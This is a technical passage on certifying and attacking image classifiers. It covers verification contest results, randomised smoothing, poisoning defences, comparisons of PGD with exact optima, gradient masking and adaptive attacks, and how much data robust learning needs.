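With α = 0, the right-hand side can be as high as 1. With α = ½, it is 0.5 for every x, which matches the triangle relaxation's bound. Every permitted α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes of all the lines step by step on a graphics processor and stop at any time.

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits an undecided ReLU into two cases, on and off. When both ReLUs are split, the output in the case where the first is on and the second is off is x, which can be as low as −1 on the full range. But the first ReLU is on only if x is at least 0. The verifier can therefore subtract βx for any positive β, because this only lowers the function where the case applies, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1, the bound rises from −1 to 0. The other three cases also give 0, so the verifier can certify that f is above −0.1, which the triangle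 relaxation alone could not do.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main part of an annual contest. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows some of its results.

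| Network | Parameters | Problems | Certified | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

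Katz and colleagues verified the same type of collision-avoidance network in 2017. Checking these properties then took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but in some of its problems the attacker can change only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simple method could certify or attack.

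### Networks trained for verification

Certificates are easier to obtain if the developer trains the network against a relaxation, as in the experiments by Salman and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way, allowing the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per test image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no attack within the budget succeeds.

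| Data | l∞ budget | Network | Accuracy without an attacker | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

With a budget of 2/255, the standard network's true accuracy under attack is between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how many undecided images are safe. The wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%, so it might be more robust even though its certified accuracy is lower. With a budget of 8/255, the network mislabels 43% of the images even without an attacker.

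When the verifier's search finishes, the answer is exact for that image and budget. A developer who finds an attack at one budget and a certificate at a slightly smaller one has an attack that is close to the smallest possible. If the search runs out of time, the developer has only bounds. The verifier does not prove that the network is an optimal defence in either case, because it does not compare the network with others.

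A certificate also depends on the verifier's code being correct. Eight of the 13 tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Some of these answers were not false certificates; one tool, for example, lost many points because a bug spoiled the counterexamples it had found. Rounding can also cause errors, as it does for linear classifiers.

False certificates can also go unnoticed. The tool ACT certified all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. But the benchmark contains few if any images with a known attack, so the contest could not have exposed a false certificate there. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Vibecheck, the contest's runner-up, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues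 hope that the contest will eventually require tools to produce proofs for the properties they certify.

### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, passes each copy through the network and returns the most common label. It does not require analysing the network's internal structure. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for this procedure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker has to move the input to change the most common label.

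Suppose there are two classes and the network gives label A to a share p of all possible noisy copies of the input, where p is more than half. An attacker who moves the input by a distance d moves the noisy copies by the same distance. The network still labels each point as before, but the copies are now at different points, so the share labelled A may fall.

To find the largest possible fall, consider every region that contains a share p of the original cloud and ask which of them contains the least of the moved cloud. Each point becomes more or less likely after the move, and how much depends only on its position along the direction of the move. The worst region therefore consists of all the points on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Since it contains a share p of the original cloud, its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input. After the move, the boundary is only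 σΦ⁻¹(p) − d away, and the share labelled A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The share of noisy copies that get label A stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), so no l2 change below that size can alter the winning label. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the attacker moves the input by 0.5, at least 61% of the noisy copies still get label A.

With more than two classes, the radius is

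(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is the share of the winning label and p₂ that of the runner-up. If these are 90% and 5%, the radius increases to 0.73.

### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For any move longer than the radius, some network has the same vote shares at the original input but a different winner at the new one. In the two-class case, this network is the flat-boundary classifier from the proof.

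Smoothing does not change a linear classifier's predictions, and the certified radius equals the input's exact distance to the boundary. In the earlier example with w = (3, −4), the input (2, 1) is 0.4 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, 78.8% of the noisy copies get the original label, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.4.

A particular network may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. Suppose the input is the number 0, σ is 0.5, and the network gives label A to every number between −0.82 and 0.82. About 90% of the noisy copies get label A, so the certified radius is again 0.64. But an attacker has to move the input by about 0.82, because moving it to the right brings the noisy copies closer to one boundary and takes them further from the other. The certificate is therefore a lower bound on how far an attacker must move the input. It does not provide an optimal attack on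 the network or show that smoothing is an optimal defence.

### The cost of smoothing

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. But no one can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling.

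Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all the copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 3.2σ with 10,000. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Labelling a photograph without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. With so few copies, the system often declines to give a label when the vote is close, and an attacker can bring the vote close to a tie with a change slightly smaller than the true robust radius.

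More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet in 2019:

| l2 radius | Accuracy without an attacker | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change one colour value of a pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

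Newer systems often use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before they classify the result. On ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, far more than the largest network in the verification contest. It also addresses the trade-off between small and large radii by letting the noise level vary with the input. The proof above requires a fixed noise level, so a certificate for such a system must also account for an attacker who changes that level.

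The diffusion model can remove too much or too little noise, which matters most at large radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these errors. At an l2 radius of 1.25, this raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0%.

Other kinds of noise give certificates for other norms. For l1 attacks of radius 1 on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists a certified accuracy of 59.4% for an earlier method that uses uniform noise and 82.0% for its own method, which replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation. A guarantee for the approximation need not hold for the network, so the two figures may not be comparable.

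### Splitting the training data

Voting also works against poisoning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies the partition-and-vote defence to deep networks. Each network learns from its own part of the training data, so inserting or deleting one example affects only one network.

The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example, for instance on a number computed from its pixel values. If the rule depended on the example's position in a list, inserting one example at the top could move all the others to different parts. The random choices made in training must also be fixed, so that networks whose data hasn't changed stay exactly the same.

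Suppose 150 networks vote for one label and 60 for another. In the worst case, each inserted example switches one network's vote from the first label to the second, which reduces the lead of 90 votes by two. After 45 insertions, the vote is tied at 105 each. The prediction withstands 45 insertions if ties go to the original label, and 44 if they don't. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two different networks, so the prediction withstands only 22 altered examples.

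On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, they did so against nine, fewer than one for every 5,000 training images.

The defence reduces accuracy because each network learns from only a small part of the data. Withstanding 500 insertions requires a lead of at least 1,000 votes, and therefore at least 1,000 networks. The handwritten-digit data set has 60,000 training images, so each network gets an average of at most 60. That can be enough to recognise digits reasonably well, but photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, withstanding nine insertions requires at least 18 networks, which leaves each with at most about 2,800 images.

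The certificate is only an upper bound on the damage, because it assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to control a network's vote, and a real attacker may need many more. The lethal dose conjecture suggests that the defence could still be optimal up to a constant factor, but only if it uses the most efficient learners. It is hard to prove that a deep network is such a learner.

### Following the weights through training

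A developer who does not want to split the data can try to bound the effect of poisoning on ordinary training. Abstract Gradient Training, an earlier method from Sosnin and colleagues, does this by computing a range for each weight after every training step. The range contains all the values an attacker could have caused.

These ranges can grow quickly. Suppose the model is a single number w, and each training step moves it halfway towards the mean m of ten examples:

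new w = w − 0.5(w − m)

The examples are all 0.40, w starts at 0.40, and the attacker may replace one example with any number from 0 to 1. The mean is then between 0.36 and 0.46, and w stays in that range however long training lasts.

After the first step, w is between 0.38 and 0.43. In the second step, w appears twice in the formula. A program that treats the two occurrences as unrelated computes a range of 0.345 to 0.47, although the true range is 0.37 to 0.445. The computed range keeps widening, and after six steps it is wider than the interval from 0 to 1. With 1,000 examples instead of ten, the attacker has less influence on the mean, but the computed range still becomes wider than that interval after 18 steps.

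A newer method, MIBP-CERT, bounds each training step by solving an optimisation problem, which can account for the fact that w is the same number in both places. But if the method passes only a range for each weight to the next step, it may still combine weights that no single poisoned data set would produce. The exact program by Sosnin and colleagues prevents this by including all the training steps at once.

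Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-CERT leave the training procedure unchanged, so certification does not reduce accuracy. They can handle larger models than the exact program, but they give only an upper bound on the damage. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the useless bounds in their small experiments to the size of the data sets, which were smaller than those in earlier studies. Like the exact program, both methods assume fixed starting weights and a fixed order of the training data.

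### Treating a very wide network as a kernel model

Gosch et al. and Sabanayagam et al. use a different simplification. In a very wide network, training changes each weight so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights.

For example, a network with one input, n hidden units and no ReLUs has a slope equal to the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ divided by √n, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two weights of each unit. The weights start at +1 or −1, and the slope starts at zero. Training can raise the slope by 1 by changing each weight by 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 units and 0.0005 for a million. The effect of each weight therefore changes less during training in a wider network.

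In the limit of infinite width, the network becomes a kernel model, which is linear in a fixed set of features. Fitting it with a convex loss is a convex problem, so its optimality conditions can replace the training steps in the attacker's optimization problem. If only labels can be flipped, the attacker's problem needs one binary variable for each label. A solver can then find an attack on the kernel model and prove that it is optimal.

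Sosnin and colleagues describe an exact certificate of this kind for graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. For a network of finite width, the attack may not be optimal and the certificate may not hold, unless someone also bounds the difference between the network and the kernel model.

### A wrong label with a valid certificate

A certificate covers only the system and the kind of attack that the proof describes. Randomised smoothing certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not the network's answer to a single image. If a developer removes the vote to save time, the certificate no longer applies. Similarly, a certificate for the vote of 210 networks trained on separate parts of the data doesn't cover a single network trained on all of it.

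The choice of norm also leaves out many changes that people would hardly notice. If shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel flips 50 pixels along its edges between black and white, the change has an l2 size of √50, or about 7.1, far beyond the radius of 1.25 in the results above. Verifiers can certify a network against some other kinds of change, such as small camera movements, but the developer has to specify each kind in advance.

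An attacker who is not restricted to the chosen norm can even obtain a certificate for a wrong label. In the example with w = (3, −4), the classifier correctly labels the input (2, 1) as +, with a certified radius of 0.4. If the attacker changes the first feature from 2 to 0, the classifier labels the input as −, with a certified radius of 0.8, twice as large as before. The certificate is still valid, because it guarantees only that inputs within 0.8 of the altered one get the same label. But someone who sees only the altered input and treats a large radius as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong label.

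Ghiasi and colleagues showed in 2020 that attackers can make certified image classifiers give an altered image a wrong label with a large certified radius, using alterations that exceed the norm budget. A deployed system therefore cannot use the certified radius to tell whether an input is genuine. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers measure it on unaltered test images with known labels.

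## How close do heuristic attacks come to the optimum?

Most published robustness figures for deep networks come from heuristic attacks, which give only a lower bound on the robust error. Researchers have measured how much these attacks miss on small networks by comparing their results with exact answers, but they have to judge attacks on larger networks in other ways.

### Projected gradient descent

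The standard heuristic attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent (PGD). It looks for the permitted change that gives the highest loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is −ln p if the network gives the correct label a probability of p. Under an l∞ budget, the attack repeats one update:

new x = P(x + a·sign(g))

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and a is the step size. P is the projection, which moves any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and a step moves it to 0.54, the projection sets it to 0.53.

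Against a linear model, the optimal attack given by the dual-norm formula is a single step that uses the whole budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested this step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, the error rose from 1.6% to 99%, and no other attack within that budget could have raised it further. The same step also fooled a deep network on 89.4% of digits, but it only approximates the optimal attack on a deep network, so a better attack might have fooled the network on more.

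In a deep network, the gradient changes from place to place, so the search can get stuck. Suppose the input is the number 0 and the budget is 1. As the input increases, the margin falls from 1 to a low of 0.6 when the input is 0.4, then rises. As the input decreases, the margin first rises to 1.1 at −0.1, then falls steadily to −0.25 at −1. A search that starts at 0 moves right and gets stuck near 0.4, although moving to −1 would flip the label. Attackers therefore restart the search from random points within the budget. In this example, 45% of the starting points lie to the left of −0.1 and lead to a successful attack, so ten random starts all fail only about once in 400 attempts.

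Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a few images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

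Random restarts cannot rule out such outliers. Finding none in 100,000 starts suggests that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. But for an image with 784 pixels, a region that spans half the permitted range of every pixel contains only about one in 10²³⁶ of the possible starting points.

### Training a network against the search

Adversarial training of a deep network uses PGD in place of the exact worst case. For each batch of training images, the program attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this adjustment if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ReLU networks attacked with PGD, but the loss on attacked images still fell consistently in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

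Training against a relaxation minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. In adversarial training, the loss can therefore fall while the true worst case stays high. For example, when Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the single-step attack and a large budget, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no robustness against PGD. Training against PGD requires a large enough network, and some small ones ended up predicting the same class for every image.

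The table shows the accuracy of their larger networks, trained with PGD, under increasingly thorough attacks:

| Attack | Handwritten digits, l∞ budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, l∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

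Accuracy on the digits was still falling as the attack used more steps and starting points, so the true accuracy under attack may be below 89.3%.

### Comparisons with exact answers

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how far an attack is from the optimum by using the verifier Reluplex to find the smallest change that makes a network give a digit a chosen wrong label. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units. They tested ten images with all nine wrong labels for each, or 90 problems per network and norm. They started from the change found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient search for the smallest successful change, and narrowed down the minimum to within 0.001.

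| Network | Norm | Problems solved exactly | Average change found by the attack | Average exact minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | l∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack was close to optimal on average, but in many individual cases the smallest successful change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. In the most extreme cases, the gradient initially pointed away from the smallest successful change, and the search ended at a worse local optimum. Starting with a random step did not help much. The verifier solved fewer than half of the l∞ problems for the ordinary network, so the gap on the rest is unknown. The solved problems tended to be those where a small change was enough.

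The exact answers also show that adversarial training worked on this small network. On the 35 problems that the verifier solved for both networks under l∞, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn this result for those images and labels. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one.

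Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact answers for all the test images of handwritten digits. The table shows their results for four convolutional networks with 4,804 ReLUs, each trained against a relaxation. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

| l∞ budget | Error without an attacker | Robust error found by PGD | Exact robust error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
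|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD failed most often when the smallest successful change was close to the budget. An attack can therefore be nearly optimal in distance but still miss many images. For example, an attack that always needs 10% more than the minimum misses every image whose smallest successful change is between 91% and 100% of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this to make a network look robust under PGD when it is not, by training it so that the smallest successful change lies just inside the budget for as many images as possible.

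All these networks are small and old. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that finding exact solutions takes too much computation for large networks trained in the ordinary way, so the gaps measured on small networks may be a poor guide to those on large ones.

### When a failed search looks like robustness

A gradient attack can also fail completely on a model that is easy to fool, which is known as gradient masking. In the earlier example with w = (3, −4) and the input (2, 1), the smallest l∞ change that reaches the boundary is 0.286. If a developer adds a step that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1, a tiny change to the input no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. But an attacker can now flip the label with a smaller change of 0.26, to (1.74, 1.26). The model rounds this to (1.7, 1.3), which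 gives a score of 5.1 − 5.2 = −0.1.

To get around the rounding, the attacker computes the prediction with the rounding step but the gradient without it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this method against defences with steps that have no useful gradient. For defences that make random choices, they averaged the gradient over many such choices. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The table gives some of the results:

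| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a series of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
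| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The paper that introduced random resizing described an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradients made it practical.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not depend on masked gradients, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack remained at 47%. Adding thermometer encoding reduced this to 30%, because the developers had trained the combined network against an attack that was too weak.

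Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a search is failing:

- One large step fools the network more often than many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the gradient does better than one with full access.
- Some images remain correctly classified even when the budget is unlimited.
- Random sampling finds successful changes where the gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget does not lead to more successful attacks.

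The original evaluation of thermometer encoding with adversarial training suggested that its attack with full access to the network was not optimal. That attack left the network's accuracy at 80%, while images designed to fool a different network lowered it to 67%.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence it targets. Almost no developers tested their defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether this had made the evaluations reliable. They chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

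The re-evaluations needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even perfectly optimising it could fail to produce a successful attack.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy exactly can fail even when a successful change exists. Suppose there are three classes and only two permitted changes. After the first change, the network gives the correct label a probability of 34% and the other two labels 33% each. The cross-entropy is 1.08, but the network still predicts the correct label. After the second, it gives the correct label 45% and one wrong label 55%, so it predicts the wrong label, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. The attack would choose the first change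 and fail. The attacker could instead maximise the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is positive only if the predicted label is wrong.

No single strategy worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A defence may therefore survive an adaptive attack only because the attacker overlooked its weakness.

### The best of many attacks

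Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves the network with 60% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both can fool it on 70 images, so its accuracy is at most 30%.

AutoAttack measures robustness with a fixed set of attacks, some of which use gradients and some of which only query the model. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, uses it to compare defences under the same conditions. In a large study, AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the original publications had reported for almost all the defences tested.

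Developers may design defences that resist AutoAttack but not other attacks. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to report the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, apparently as it stood in 2024. The top model had an accuracy of 93.27% without an attacker and 71.07% under AutoAttack, with the standard l∞ budget of 8/255. No other attack had reduced the model's accuracy below 71.07%.

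This is about twice the certified accuracy that Ladner and colleagues reported for a different network with the same budget. Unlike certified accuracy, however, it could fall if someone finds a better attack.

The best known attack is a useful reference point, but comparing other attacks with it can understate how far they are from the optimum. Suppose the smallest successful change is 0.20 and the best of ten attacks needs 0.25. A new attack that needs 0.26 is 4% worse than the best known result but 30% worse than the optimum. Adding more attacks may not help if they all follow the same misleading gradient. Carlini and colleagues found that when their attack did poorly for one wrong label, it often did poorly for the same image's other wrong labels.

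### Can AI agents do the work?

More recently, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could write adaptive attacks when given the code of published defences. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy by more than half. The best agents defeated most of the defences in a set of teaching exercises, but only about a fifth of those with real research code.

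Programming difficulties explain many of the agents' failures. Each agent first had to get the defence running in a form that accepts an image and returns probabilities, then compute a useful gradient. The agent that did best on research code completed the first step for 31 of 51 implementations and the second for 22. No agent defeated any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

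The agents used models from early 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The early successes are still evidence that adaptive attacks can be automated, because the agents wrote a separate attack for each defence. Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers, which may have been in the models' training data. But giving the agents those papers did not significantly improve their results.

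### Do surviving defences earn trust, as ciphers do?

Heuristic attacks work on networks far too large for an exact verifier. A successful attack also demonstrates a real failure that anyone can check, whereas certification may fail only because the relaxation is loose.

Surviving many attacks can also be evidence for a defence. People trust ciphers partly because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. Adversarial training has a similar record on a smaller scale. Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims with methods that defeated other defences. The exact results on the small digit network also support adversarial training.

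Mądry and colleagues consider attackers who use only gradients, and compare this to the way cryptographers consider attackers with limited computing time. But a limit on computing time still lets the attacker use any method that fits within it, and a real attacker does not have to use gradients.

The comparison is also weak because defences get less scrutiny than major ciphers. Cryptographers concentrate on a few standard ciphers, while researchers have published hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers. Later work has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Carlini and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics do not usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so there is little reward for attacking any particular one. A defence may therefore remain unbroken because nobody has seriously tried to break it.

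A standard cipher also stays the same for years, but retraining a network produces a new model, for which an old attack may no longer be a good test. Defended networks also provide much less protection than ciphers. The adversarially trained network that survived the 2018 attacks still mislabelled more than half of the attacked photographs, whereas a cipher that failed to protect half of all messages would be considered broken.

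## Do results on simple models predict how deep networks behave?

Heuristic attacks show that deep networks are easy to fool, but not why. Many researchers look for the reason in simpler models and hope that it also applies to deep networks.

A theorem about a simple model proves that something can happen, and the proof often suggests a cause, but it does not bound the error of any other model. Whether the explanation applies to deep networks depends on what the proof uses. Some proofs, including those of limits that hold for every learner, use only assumptions about the data, so their results apply to a deep network whose data meet those assumptions. Other proofs use the form of the classifier, such as the fact that a linear score is a weighted sum of the features. A deep network does not necessarily have the weaknesses that these proofs identify.

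### How many examples does robustness take?

In the saddle point for two Gaussian classes, the defender knew the class centres. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, ask how many examples a learner needs when it has to estimate those centres.

Suppose there are 10,000 features. The centre of class + is +1 or −1 in each feature, the centre of class − is the opposite, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees one example of class + and uses it as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is off by about 5, although its correct value is only 1 or −1. These errors mostly cancel on a new input. The margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

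Under attack, the errors in the weights no longer cancel. The optimal l∞ attack lowers the margin by the budget e times the sum of the absolute weights, and the errors raise that sum from 10,000 to about 40,700. A budget of 0.25 therefore removes the average margin and brings the robust error to about one half. If the learner averages four examples instead, the errors in the weights are half as large. The same attack then lowers the margin by only about 5,400, and the robust error is well below 1%.

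Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with d features and noise proportional to d^(1/4), one example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. For an equally low robust error, a number of examples proportional to e²√d is enough, where e is the attack budget and is neither tiny nor above 0.25. With fewer than about e²√d/log d examples, every learner has an expected robust error close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. At a fixed budget, robust learning therefore takes roughly ten times as many examples when there are 100 times as many features, while ordinary learning still takes one.

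The lower bound applies to deep networks too, because the proof makes assumptions only about the data. After a few examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of the centre is still close to zero. If all these estimates are smaller than e, the attacker can subtract them from every input of class + and add them to every input of class −. The two classes then look the same, given what the learner has seen.

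This argument assumes that the centre is random and that the learner knows nothing else about it. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be less noisy than the data in their model, and that convolutional networks are designed around some properties of images. Either could reduce the number of examples needed.

They also trained networks on random subsets of three image data sets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. In all three, reaching a given accuracy took many more images under attack than without an attacker. On the house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did. A network adversarially trained on all of CIFAR-10 learned to classify the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test images. The network was evidently large enough to fit the attacked images, so a shortage of data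 is a plausible explanation for the gap.

### Has more data helped?

Later work on CIFAR-10 partly supports this explanation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 500 million samples, 10,000 times as many as in the original training set. Most of the samples were synthetic images. The network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It was also large and the training method had improved, so data alone does not account for the gain over 47%.

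To separate the effects, they trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With good synthetic images, the best use of a computing budget was to increase N and D at about the same rate. The fit also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this limit to the attacks. Of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named in the label. Their human evaluators were three members of the research team, so this is a rough estimate.

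In a broader comparison, model size mattered more than the amount of data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the average success rate of attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. At that rate, going from the smallest data set to the largest would lower it by only about 13 points. But these attacks covered parts of the image or changed its style, without a limit on the size of the change, and most of the networks had no adversarial training, so the results are weak evidence about the kind of robustness in the theorem.

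*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a reanalysis of adversarially trained text classifiers, cites earlier evidence that larger models may need fewer adversarial examples, although each round of training takes more computation. On a spam task, it finds that larger models also needed less computation for their defence, relative to their original training, to reduce the attack's success rate to 10%. No model reached that target when trained against a weaker attack.

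*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) examines a synthetic task in which a model learns from examples in its input. The number of extra examples needed to withstand an attack grew with the square of the attack's budget, as in the Gaussian theorem, but the growth was 44% slower for the largest model than for the smallest. Because the task is simple, the result cannot show that the rate holds for image classifiers. The studies of image classifiers also do not test how the amount of data needed grows with the number of features.

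*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning for the hardest data sources, up to a constant factor. If some rule in a class is always correct under attack, the number of examples needed to reach a robust error of r is at most proportional to the class's VC dimension divided by r, for a fixed confidence level.

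This is consistent with the Gaussian result. Linear classifiers with 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so in the worst case, reaching 1% error takes on the order of a million examples even without an attacker. The Gaussian task is unusually easy without an attacker. An attack makes it harder, but still far easier than the worst case.

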